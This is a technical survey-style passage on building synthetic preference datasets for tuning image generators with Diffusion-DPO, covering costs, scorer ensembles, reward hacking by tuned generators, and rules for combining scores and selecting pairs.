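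The main sampling setting besides the seed is the guidance scale. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the guidance scale exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. A higher scale makes images fit the prompt more closely but tends to oversaturate their colors. Pick-a-Pic used a range of guidance scales, according to *FestDPO* (2026), which makes the candidates more varied. However, a label may then partly reflect the guidance scale, which a user can change without training. For this reason, *DyCoRM* kept the settings uniform for its open generators. It used the default settings for commercial ones.

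### What Syn-Pic cost

Karthik and colleagues put the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2 at about $50,000 and the cost of a synthetic dataset of similar scale at about $200. The first figure is based on 959,000 comparisons at five cents each, or $47,950. Pick-a-Pic's users voted for free, so this estimates what paid annotators would have charged, and it excludes the cost of producing the images. The second figure includes $185.60 for producing 232,000 images and less than $20 for running the five scorers.

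The two datasets differ in size. Human labels for Syn-Pic's 348,000 pairs would cost $17,400 at five cents each, and the images would cost the same whoever labelled them. For the same pairs, the total is therefore about $17,600 with human labels and $206 with scorers, a factor of 85 instead of 250. The $206 also excludes the cost of the human votes behind the scorers, because earlier teams had already collected those votes.

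Karthik and colleagues separately report that producing and scoring the images took 10 GPU-days on Nvidia A100s, or 240 GPU-hours. Dividing $205.60 by 240 implies a price of $0.86 an hour. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs itself, published a comparison of A100 prices in November 2026. The table applies some of those prices to Syn-Pic and to the training run, which used eight A100s for 16 hours, or 128 GPU-hours.

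| Provider and card | Price per hour | Producing and scoring the images | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Syn-Pic's budget | $0.86 | $206 | $110 |
| Vast.ai, 40 GB | $0.59 | $142 | $76 |
| Thunder Compute, 80 GB | $1.09 | $262 | $140 |
| Lambda, 40 GB | $1.99 | $478 | $255 |
| AWS, 80 GB | $3.43 | $823 | $439 |
| Google Cloud, 80 GB | $5.03 | $1,207 | $644 |

The $200 figure is realistic on a marketplace such as Vast.ai, where independent hosts rent out their machines. The same work costs four to six times as much at the large cloud providers. Rental prices have risen, which may explain some of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for the H100, the A100's successor, went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Even at Google's price, the whole dataset would cost about a fourteenth as much as human labels alone.

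Scoring accounts for less than a tenth of the $206, so adding a sixth scorer would hardly change the budget, while doubling the number of candidates would nearly double it. A team pays for the images once and can reuse them for many training runs. Training takes little compute compared with methods that use the scorer during training. Karthik and colleagues put those methods at 64 to 95 GPU-days for the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, at half the resolution.

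### Larger datasets and ViPO

| Dataset | Prompts | Pairs | Pixels a side | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 58,960 | 959,040, including ties | 512–768 | Users of a web application |
| HPDv3 | 202,274 | 1.17 million | 256–1,024 | People |
| Syn-Pic | About 58,000 | About 348,000 | 1,024 | Five scorers |
| ViPO | 1 million | 1 million | 1,024 | Vision-language models, text recognition and altered captions |

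A public website can collect human labels at an even larger scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer trained on about 5 million pairs of votes from the Arena Leaderboard, covering more than 100 generators.

ViPO's labels are synthetic, but they don't come from PickScore or similar scorers. Li and colleagues used a different procedure for each kind of pair:

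- **Fit to the prompt:** a vision-language model changed one to three details of a caption, such as the season or a person's pose. The generator Seedream-3.0 made an image from each version, and the image from the original caption automatically won.
- **Rendered text:** text-recognition software checked the spelling. If both images passed or both failed, the vision-language model Seed-VL-1.5 chose between them.
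- **People:** Seed-VL-1.5 chose the image with the more accurate human figure.
- **Aesthetics and composition:** Seed-VL-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Q-Insight voted.

The last three categories (people, aesthetics and composition) contain 600,000 pairs, and one image in each pair comes from Seedream-3.0. If the judges usually preferred that image, a generator could learn much of this data by recognising Seedream's style. The team could not release the Seedream images for licensing reasons, so the public version replaces them with images from FLUX.2-dev and takes its labels from a vote of three newer vision-language models.

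To check the original labels, 18 people judged 40 image pairs per category. The automated labels matched their majority choice 84.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the average annotator. But the paper also reports that, across images and videos, annotators matched the majority 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.2% for the automated labels. These two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, so the claim that the automated labels beat a typical person is weakly supported.

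At Syn-Pic's rate, ViPO's two million images would cost $1,600. The true cost is probably several times higher, because Li and colleagues used much larger generators. They warn that smaller research groups may not be able to afford such a dataset. Judging with large models is also expensive. Running GPT-4o over Syn-Pic's images would have cost more than $450, over twice as much as producing them.

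Li and colleagues conclude that good data makes elaborate training losses unnecessary. Their loss, Poly-DPO, adds a term $\alpha(1-p)$ to the Diffusion-DPO loss, where $p$ is the probability that the generator being tuned implicitly assigns to the labelled preference. A positive $\alpha$ puts more weight on uncertain pairs, where $p$ is near 0.5. The best value was 8 on Pick-a-Pic v2, where five scorers all preferred the same image in only 20.79% of pairs (coin flips would give 6.25%). On ViPO the best value was close to zero, which makes Poly-DPO nearly the same as Diffusion-DPO.

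This comparison changed the training method as well as the data. Before preference training on ViPO, the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate the dataset's preferred images, a stage it didn't use with Pick-a-Pic. Imitation produced most of the improvement, raising the generator's ImageReward score from 0.18 to 0.84, and preference training then raised it to 1.02. Imitating all the images, including the rejected ones, was enough to raise the score from 0.18 to 0.77. For a generator as old as Stable Diffusion 1.5, better images seem to have mattered far more than the labels on them. The labels mattered more for FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator. Imitation cut its accuracy at rendering text from 0.49 to 0.21, and preference training then raised it to 0.69.

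## Choosing a scorer or an ensemble

Scorers take little compute to run, so a team can choose among them mainly by the quality of their labels. Yutao Shen, Junkun Yuan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in September 2025 and extended it in June 2026 as *Follow-Your-Preference++*. They tuned two inpainting generators: BrushNet, a diffusion model built on a U-Net (an older type of network), and FLUX.1 Fill, a flow-matching transformer.

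### Nine scorers, one set of candidates

For each prompt and masked image, the team produced 16 candidates that differed only by seed. They then made a separate preference pair for each scorer, using its highest-scoring candidate as the preferred image and its lowest-scoring one as the rejected image. Training was the same every time, with 2,000 steps, a beta of 2,000 and a learning rate of 0.0000001.

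The nine scorers were CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, VQAScore, HPSv3, UnifiedReward and Perception Encoder. UnifiedReward evaluates both image generation and image understanding, and Perception Encoder was trained to match images with text, much as CLIP was. As a control, the team also trained on randomly chosen pairs. It also built an ensemble that ranks the 16 candidates with each scorer and averages the nine ranks.

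GPT-4 graded the results from 0 to 100, with up to 40 points for looks, 30 for structure and 30 for fit to the prompt. The table gives the average scores on two inpainting benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench.

| Source of the pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
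| Random | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.3 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 67.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 80.3 | 57.3 | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| ImageReward | 80.3 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 81.6 | 58.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
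| Ensemble of all nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

PickScore's labels were best for BrushNet and HPSv2's were best for FLUX.1 Fill. The team attributes this to the scorers' opposite biases in brightness, composition and color, and to differences in how the two generators' images looked before alignment. The ensemble came second in three columns and sixth in the fourth. It was never more than 0.7 points behind the best scorer, whereas PickScore trailed by up to 1.1 points and HPSv2 by up to 2.8. The ensemble is therefore a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't know which scorer suits their generator.

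Many of these differences are too small to mean much. With FLUX.1 Fill, the BrushBench results for all nine scorers were within 0.9 points of each other. The reported standard deviation is 0.4 for untuned FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench and 1.2 for untuned BrushNet on EditBench. The EditBench score for untuned FLUX.1 Fill is also 67.0 in one of the team's tables and 67.5 in another. BrushNet made the clearest gains, 2.2 to 3.3 points on BrushBench, with PickScore, the ensemble and the aesthetic predictor.

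The shared training settings may also have favored PickScore. When the team later searched for the best settings for PickScore, HPSv2 and the ensemble separately, it kept the original ones for PickScore but raised the learning rate for the other two. With a learning rate 100 times higher, the final version of FLUX.1 Fill trained with the ensemble scored 87.6 on BrushBench, up from 84.6. Under the shared settings, changing the scorer had changed this generator's BrushBench score by less than a point.

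All of this assumes that GPT-4 is a good judge, which the first version of *Follow-Your-Preference++* acknowledges is untested. For the extension, the team asked volunteers to compare 500 pairs of inpainted images. GPT-4 matched their choices 86% of the time, HPSv2 82%, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor 80% each, and ImageReward 77%. GPT-4 is probably the best judge of the five, but not by enough to settle a difference of half a point.

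The team also used the nine scorers as graders, reasoning that a generator trained on a scorer's labels should at least do well on that scorer. With FLUX.1 Fill, training on labels from CLIPScore, VQAScore or Perception Encoder sometimes lowered the generator's score on that same scorer, so the team dropped these three as graders. The other six, used on two benchmarks, gave 12 comparisons per generator. The ensemble came first or second in 11 of the 12 with BrushNet and 7 of the 12 with FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4's scores are a fairer test, because the six graders also helped choose the ensemble's training pairs.

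### More candidates and more samples

The team then tested labels from HPSv2, PickScore and the ensemble with more candidates per prompt and with more training samples. Either increase generally helped, and the trends were similar on both generators and both benchmarks.

HPSv2 was the exception. As the data grew, the scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 itself kept rising, but GPT-4's rating fell significantly in the later stages. This is reward hacking, and a team that watched only the four public scorers would have missed it. A likely cause is that the top image in a larger pool wins partly on real quality and partly on features that HPSv2 overrates. Adding candidates widens the gap between the preferred and rejected images in both respects, and adding samples trains the model on those gaps more often.

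PickScore's labels scaled well but gave weaker final results. The ensemble gave the best results across the generators, benchmarks and graders.

The ensemble didn't fully prevent reward hacking, though. In the extension, the team replaced its averaged ranks with another way of combining the scores. For FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench, eight of the nine scorers then gave the results lower scores, but GPT-4's score rose from 87.6 to 88.5. The team concluded that training with the original ensemble had still exploited biases that the scorers share.

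### One scorer or five

Karthik and colleagues compared labels for ordinary text-to-image generation when they built Syn-Pic. They tuned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on random labels, labels from HPSv2.1 alone, and the combined labels of their five scorers. The comparison also included SDXL tuned on the human labels in Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives scores on the long prompts of DPG-Bench.

| Labels used to tune SDXL | DSG (fit to prompt) | VQAScore (fit to prompt) | Q-Align (visual quality) |
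|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Random | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| Human, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| Five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |

The one-point gain in DSG from random labels is surprising. Let $m$ be the input to the sigmoid in the Diffusion-DPO loss. If a pair is equally likely to have either label, its expected loss is

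$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, where the generator starts. Random labels therefore don't consistently push it toward any kind of image, and they changed almost nothing in the inpainting experiment. The gain here may be chance or a side effect of training, such as the generator becoming better or worse at denoising both images.

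Labels from HPSv2.1 beat random labels by 2.4 points and labels from the five scorers beat them by 3.2, so SDXL clearly learned something from the synthetic labels. But the five scorers beat HPSv2.1 by only 0.8 points. That is less than the gain from random labels over no training, so a difference of that size can arise without any information about preference. The five scorers also did slightly worse than HPSv2.1 on Q-Align and at best tied it on VQAScore, even though VQAScore was one of the five. The case for using five scorers instead of one is weak here, although the extra scorers take little compute to run.

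The human-labelled run used older and smaller images than Syn-Pic's, so it doesn't show whether people or scorers label better. Karthik and colleagues attribute Syn-Pic's advantage over Pick-a-Pic to image quality. A fair test would need human labels on Syn-Pic's images.

### When an ensemble helps

An ensemble corrects a scorer's mistakes when the other scorers don't make the same ones. Suppose each scorer picks the better image in 70% of pairs and the majority decides. In the second column of the table, the scorers err independently. In the third, they all misjudge the same 20% of pairs and err independently on the rest. Each scorer is still right on 70% of all pairs.

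| Number of scorers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 20% of pairs misjudged by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

With shared errors, the ensemble cannot be right more than 80% of the time, however many scorers it has. With nine scorers, nearly all the remaining mistakes are shared ones, which are the most harmful kind if they all favor the same type of image.

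An ensemble can even make a shared bias worse. If each of five scorers independently scores the worse image higher in 70% of pairs of a certain kind, the majority will do so in 84% of them. The extension of *Follow-Your-Preference++* reports that a later version of the ensemble amplified the biases its scorers shared. To offset them, the team gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, neither of which was trained on preference votes.

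Scorers with similar backbones or training data are likely to make the same errors. Three of Syn-Pic's five scorers (HPSv2.1, MPS and PickScore) are CLIP models, and VQAScore uses CLIP's image encoder. If that encoder doesn't capture a malformed hand, four of the five can't penalise it. But scorers with the same backbone can differ. PickScore and HPSv2 both use the same large version of CLIP but learned different preferences from different data, which is why averaging them produced a more balanced result.

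A team can measure how much two scorers' errors overlap on a small sample of human-labelled pairs. If each scorer disagrees with people on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 9%. If both are wrong on nearly 30%, the second scorer adds almost nothing. Having several people judge each pair is best, because with only one judge, an unusual vote makes both scorers look wrong at once.

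A weak scorer can also make an ensemble worse. When Shen's team removed VQAScore from the inpainting ensemble, GPT-4's BrushBench rating rose from 87.6 to 89.0 for FLUX.1 Fill and from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet, though the second change is within the noise.

Ba and colleagues saw a larger effect when they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by passing the scorers' gradients directly into the generator. They combined ICT and HP, which match human choices about 88% of the time, with the less accurate CLIP and HPS. Training on an equal mix of all four improved 27% of images on both ICT and HP, compared with 36% when they trained on HP alone. With the mix, 83% of images improved on HPS but only 52% on HP, so HPS, a weaker scorer, seems to have dominated the training.

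The human evaluation also suggests that HP alone made better images than a mix of four scorers. Ten annotators preferred the team's final method, which drops weak scorers once they cause visible damage, to the mix 80% of the time but to HP alone only 61% of the time. These results come from a method that uses scorers during training and adds up their raw scores. Weak scorers may do less damage when they only vote on fixed pairs.

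### Stronger generators

Most of these scorers learned from images that are now several years old. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) used PickScore to score 307,772 newer images from four strong open generators: Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage. On the scale they used, each generator's average fell between 0.887 and 0.907, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the average. They compared this with GenEval 2, a benchmark that separately checks each requirement in a prompt, such as an object, a count or a position. Its scores varied by 18% to 23% of their average.

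The percentages exaggerate the contrast because PickScore's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 0.8 from every score would raise the variation from under 5% of the average to about 40%, but it wouldn't change the order of any two images, and Diffusion-DPO labels depend only on that order.

In a second, more informative test, Yu and Lu took pairs of images made for the same prompt and checked whether PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked them the same way. The two scorers agreed on only 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, where chance would give 50%. On current images, PickScore therefore provides very little information about whether the requested objects, counts and positions are right. It may still predict which image people find more attractive, which GenEval 2 doesn't measure.

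Yu and Lu also tuned two of these generators with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new images during training. With the method's original preference scorer, FLUX.2-dev's GenEval 2 score fell from 83.2 to 81.9, and Qwen-Image-2512's barely changed. With GenEval 2's own checks as the reward, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 83.2 to 84.5 and Qwen-Image-2512's from 78.0 to 79.6.

In fixed pairs, the scorer's errors can also determine more of the labels as the generator improves, because the real differences between its candidates shrink while the scorer's errors may not.

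HPSv3 has a larger backbone than HPSv2 and was trained on images from a wider range of generators, changes meant to help it score newer generators' images. In the inpainting comparison, however, its labels were no better overall than HPSv2's.

A follow-up, *HPSv3++*, adds human judgments of images from a single strong generator, Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image produced six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators compared two of the six, judging fit to the prompt and aesthetic quality separately. These pairs resemble the ones a team would make from its own generator's images. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs.

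| Scorer | Aesthetic quality | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| ImageReward | 58.5% | 63.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 57.9% | 67.1% |
| HPSv3 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3++ | 79.1% | 88.1% |

HPSv3's figures are almost certainly too high, because it helped to filter the data. HPSv3 and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judged every pair, and the developers discarded a pair if both disagreed with the annotator, so the filter removed only pairs that HPSv3 had got wrong. The aesthetic pairs fell from 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-fit pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If the filter explains the whole reduction, HPSv3 agreed with only about 53% of the original aesthetic labels and 48% of the prompt-fit labels, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

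Another result supports this suspicion. The developers also had a version of HPSv3 with a newer backbone. It did slightly better than the original on HPSv3's own test set but six to seven points worse on the filtered Qwen-Image pairs.

The filter may also have helped HPSv3++, since HPSv3++ started from that version of HPSv3 and its backbone belongs to the same family as the other judge. A human comparison avoids this problem. The developers tuned Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO twice, once with each scorer, and 12 annotators who compared the results on 100 prompts preferred the HPSv3++ images 77.5% of the time. This shows that HPSv3++ is the better scorer to use during training, but the comparison does not show the same for fixed pairs.

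HPSv3++ has no such advantage on older images, where it agreed with people slightly less often than HPSv3 on test pairs from the ImageReward data (66.0% against 66.8%) and from Pick-a-Pic (70.5% against 72.2%). The best scorer therefore depends on which generator made the candidates. At five cents a judgment, a team can have people label 500 pairs of its own images for $25, which is enough to measure the accuracy of several scorers to within about four percentage points each.

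### Vision-language models as judges

Another option is to ask a general vision-language model about each image. *AGFSync* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. One language model wrote 45,800 prompts, and another turned each prompt into questions whose correct answer was always "yes". The generator being tuned made eight candidate images per prompt, and the vision-language model BLIP-2 answered the questions for each image. The share of correct answers measured how well the image fit the prompt. The team combined this share with a CLIP score and an aesthetic score in a weighted sum, then paired the highest-scoring image for each prompt with the lowest.

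Separate questions can show which part of a prompt an image gets wrong, whereas PickScore gives only one number. But the questions helped little when used alone. The table shows Stable Diffusion 1.5's results on TIFA, a benchmark that also tests images with questions.

| Scores used to choose the pairs | CLIP score | Correct answers | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 27.0 | 77.1% | 48.0 |
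| Questions only | 27.1 | 77.4% | 45.7 |
| CLIP only | 27.2 | 77.7% | 47.3 |
| Aesthetic only | 27.0 | 76.8% | 48.6 |
| PickScore only | 27.1 | 78.0% | 47.8 |
| Questions, CLIP and aesthetic | 27.3 | 78.7% | 49.1 |

Training on the questions alone raised the share of correct answers by 0.3 points, less than training on CLIP or PickScore did. The three-part combination did best on every measure, including the aesthetic score, which had a weight of only 10% in the sum. On that score it beat even training on the aesthetic score alone, so some of the small differences are probably noise. The same three measures were used to choose the pairs and to evaluate the results.

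For a more independent check, An and colleagues asked GPT-4V to compare images from the tuned and original generators. It preferred the tuned version 68% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 62% for SDXL. They also showed 58 students nine of the pairs in which GPT-4V had preferred the tuned image, and the students agreed with it 78% of the time. Nine pairs is a small sample, and it excludes pairs where GPT-4V preferred the original.

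Newer vision-language models are far more capable than BLIP-2, and they labelled much of the ViPO dataset. But they have their own biases. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, missed photographic detail. An accurate scorer may also not be enough when a strong generator supplies all the candidates. Yu and Lu used Qwen3-VL-8B to check whether images from FLUX.2-dev met each requirement in the prompt, then trained the generator to imitate its own best images. Keeping the best four of every eight images raised its GenEval 2 score only from 83.2 to 83.3. Keeping the best three of every 64 raised it to 83.9, but required generating 65,536 images for 1,024 prompts. Because the generator trained only on its best images, these results don't show how much more it could have learned from pairs that included the failures.

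## Combining scores and selecting pairs

A preference pair needs one winner and one loser, so a team that uses several scorers must decide how to combine their scores and which candidates to pair.

For example, two scorers might rate four images made for one prompt, the first on how well each image fits the prompt (alignment) and the second on its appeal. Image A scores (2, 0), B scores (1, 1), C scores (0, 2) and D scores (−1, −1). A follows the prompt best, C looks best, B is a compromise, and D is worst on both.

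### Why raw scores don't add up

Scorers use different scales. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) scored images from the original SDXL, which averaged 11.30 on MPS, 0.826 on VQAScore and 5.95 on VILA, an aesthetic scorer with a scale from 1 to 10. If the raw scores are added, the different averages don't affect how the images rank, but the different spreads do. VQAScore is a probability, so even a perfect image can score only 0.17 above SDXL's average. A small lead on VILA would outweigh that, so VQAScore would rarely decide the winner.

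A one-point gap also means different things for different scorers. For a scorer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, it means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image. For VILA, it is one step on an aesthetic scale, and for VQAScore, it is the largest possible gap.

The same score gap can mean different things for different prompts. Ba and colleagues scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts with ICT and found that both the range of scores and the highest score depended on the prompt. When a team compares only images for the same prompt, differences in the highest score don't matter, but differences in range do, because a gap that is unusually large for one prompt may be ordinary for another.

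Using a single scorer avoids these problems but neglects whatever that scorer doesn't measure. When Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on VILA's labels alone, the tuned model beat the original 81.8% of the time on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAScore.

### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum. The team multiplies each score by a chosen weight, adds the results and ranks the images by their totals. With equal weights, A, B and C all total 2 and D totals −2. If the appeal scorer used a scale ten times as large, C would total 20, B 11 and A 2. C would then rank first instead of tying with A and B, even though each scorer would still rank the images in the same order.

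Weights can correct for scale, but someone has to choose them, and Lee and colleagues point out that the best weights may depend on the prompt. In the example, no positive weights would let B win outright, because B's scores are exactly halfway between A's and C's, so its weighted total is too.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* uses the average rank for its ensemble, which avoids the scale problem because changing the scale of either score doesn't change the ranks. Rank 1 is best, so the candidate with the lowest average wins. A ranks first on alignment and third on appeal, B ranks second on both, and C ranks third on alignment and first on appeal. All three tie with an average of 2, and D averages 4.

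For Syn-Pic, Karthik and colleagues count wins. With each scorer, they compare every image with every other image for the prompt and give the higher-scoring one a win. With $n$ scorers and $k$ images, an image with $C_i$ wins gets the score

$$\phi(x_i) = \frac{C_i}{n(k-1)}$$

In Syn-Pic, each image is compared with three others on five scorers, which makes 15 comparisons per image. The example has only two scorers, alignment and appeal, so each image has six. A wins three comparisons on alignment and one on appeal, B wins two on each, and C wins one on alignment and three on appeal. All three therefore have a win share of 4/6, and D has zero.

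The win share and the average rank always put images in the same order, provided that no scorer gives two images the same score. An image that a scorer ranks in place $m$ beats $k - m$ opponents, so

$$\phi = \frac{k - \text{average rank}}{k - 1}$$

Both methods give an image as much credit for a narrow win as for a large one.

The calibrated reward in CaPO (calibrated preference optimization), the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps some of that information. For each scorer, it converts the score gap between an image and each of its opponents into a chance of winning, then averages these chances:

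$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i, c) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x_i, c) - r(x_j, c)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates for prompt $c$. On alignment, A leads its opponents by 1, 2 and 3 points. The sigmoid turns these leads into 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953, which average 0.855. On appeal, A gets 0.373, so its average over the two scorers is 0.614. VQAScore doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, so Lee and colleagues divide one image's score by the sum of both images' scores. An image with a VQAScore of 0.9 would have a 60% chance of beating one with 0.6.

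| Image | Sum | Sum, appeal × 10 | Average rank | Win share | Calibrated reward | Calibrated reward, appeal × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.614 | 0.594 |
| B (1, 1) | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.647 |
| C (0, 2) | 2 | 20 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.614 | 0.687 |
| D (−1, −1) | −2 | −11 | 4 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.073 |

On the original scale, the compromise, B, has a slightly higher calibrated reward than A. The sigmoid flattens out for large gaps, so A's big lead on alignment adds less to its reward than B's moderate results on both scorers add to B's.

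The calibrated reward still depends on scale. Multiplying the appeal scores by ten turns nearly every appeal comparison into a certain win or loss, and C comes first. If they are divided by ten instead, every image's calibrated reward for appeal falls between 0.45 and 0.55, so the ranking depends almost entirely on alignment and A comes first. *Follow-Your-Preference++* raises this objection, noting that the formula ignores differences in variance between scorers. It counts plain wins instead of applying the sigmoid, which is the same as Syn-Pic's win share.

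The team compared the two formulas on inpainting, using CaPO's training loss for both. With either formula, GPT-4 rated FLUX.1 Fill 88.5 out of 100 and BrushNet 83.7. The win-share version scored higher on most of the nine scorers, but only that version gave two of them extra weight. The choice of formula seems to matter little in practice.

In another test, the team weighted each scorer's ranks by the GPT-4 rating its labels had received in the earlier experiment. With FLUX.1 Fill, those ratings were within a point of each other on BrushBench, so the weights can't have differed by much more than 1%. Such similar weights would do little more than break ties between candidates, yet the generator's rating rose from 87.6 to 89.2. Much of that rise may be ordinary variation between training runs, and so may other gains of about a point.

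Ranks and win shares also depend on which other candidates are in the pool. If a fifth image, E, is added with scores of (0.5, −2), A beats it on both scorers, but C beats it only on appeal. A's win share becomes 6/8 and C's 5/8, so adding a poor image breaks the tie between them without changing either one's scores.

### Best against worst, all pairs and margins

The most common selection rule pairs the highest-ranked candidate with the lowest. In the four-image example, D is always the loser. The winner is C if the team adds the scores with appeal multiplied by ten, and B if it uses the original calibrated rewards. If it uses ranks, the winner is chosen at random from A, B and C.

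In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward. They then compared DPO training on the pair with the largest score gap, the pair with the smallest gap, and all six pairs. The largest-gap pairs gave the fastest progress and the best final result, the smallest-gap pairs gave the slowest progress, and using all six fell in between. The researchers assumed that ImageReward orders images as people would, so their test doesn't address what happens when a large gap comes from a scoring error.

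Pairing the highest-scored image with the lowest-scored one is especially vulnerable to scoring errors. Suppose a scorer overrates one image in every 100, placing it above any normal image. With two candidates per prompt, at least one overrated image appears for 2% of prompts. With 16 candidates this rises to 15%, and with 500 to 99%, and each time the rule marks an overrated image as preferred. Averaging ranks over several scorers limits the damage, because even an extremely high score from one scorer counts only as a first place.

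*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of language models, got the best results by choosing a rejected answer about two standard deviations below the average reward instead of the lowest one. This would change little for a team with 16 images per prompt, because the worst of 16 is typically only 1.8 standard deviations below average if the scores follow a bell curve. With 500 images, the worst is about three below, and the choice could matter.

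Using all pairs gives more training data from the same images, but it includes pairs with nearly equal scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues give the example of four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Three of the six pairs contain the clear winner, and the order in the other three could easily be noise.

The middle images have less influence than the number of pairs suggests. Early in training, when every pair has about the same effect, an image's net effect is its wins minus its losses. For four ranked images this gives +3, +1, −1 and −3, so the best and worst images have the most influence. In the worked example, ranking by win share gives only three usable pairs (A over D, B over D and C over D), because A, B and C are tied and ties provide no label.

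A team can also use every pair whose score gap exceeds a minimum margin. This removes many doubtful labels, but a fixed margin has the same scale problem as a sum. In the example, none of the six pairs passes a margin of 5 on the summed scores, but all of them pass if appeal is multiplied by ten.

Selecting pairs by margin also changes which prompts the generator learns from. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measured this on Pick-a-Pic v2, where most pairs have a small PickScore margin. Selecting only the pairs with the largest margins lowered the average prompt quality, as rated by a language model, from 6.81 to 5.71 out of 10. The selected prompts also had a less varied vocabulary, although their meanings were slightly more varied.

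To counter this, the method adds prompt quality and variety to the selection score and initially allows at most five pairs per prompt. It kept less than 0.5% of the dataset, and human raters preferred the resulting SDXL model 17% more than one trained on the full dataset. The method uses the size of the PickScore gap but not its direction, so it can select human-labelled pairs in which the rejected image has a much higher PickScore. This can't happen when the same scorer provides both the label and the margin.

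Discarding pairs whose scores differ by less than a set margin may remove the cases a team most wants to fix. If a prompt asks for five dogs, a scorer may rate an attractive picture of four dogs almost as highly as one of five. The margin would remove that pair, even though it contains an error that training should correct.

A strict margin can also leave very little data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The tuned model's win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest with a margin of three. The number of training updates also changed, but the similar win rates suggest that the exact margin matters less than its effect on dataset size.

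### Pareto frontiers

All these rules reduce an image's scores to one number before choosing pairs. CaPO's selection rule keeps the scorers separate. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The procedure for each prompt is:

1. Compute every image's calibrated reward on each scorer.
2. Put the images that no other image dominates on the upper frontier.
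3. Put the images that dominate no other image on the lower frontier.
4. Remove any image that appears on both.
5. During training, draw a winner from the upper frontier and a loser from the lower one.

In the example, A beats B on alignment but loses on appeal, so neither dominates the other. The same holds for A and C and for B and C. All three dominate D, so they form the upper frontier and D is the only loser. Multiplying the appeal scores by ten doesn't change this, because dominance depends only on which score is higher. The team doesn't need to choose weights, and B has the same chance of being drawn as A and C.

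This also means that an image can win despite being weak on one criterion. With E (0.5, −2) back in the set, A and B both dominate it, and it dominates nothing, so it joins D on the lower frontier. The rule can then pair C with E and mark C as preferred, although E fits the prompt better. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) warns that DPO may make a generator worse on a criterion when the preferred image scores lower on it.

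A stricter rule would accept a pair only if the winner dominates the loser. *GPDPO* (2026), a method for training with several rewards, builds its pairs this way. In the five-image example, this rule would reject the pair C over E and keep the other five frontier pairs. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* argues that training only on pairs without conflicts wastes data.

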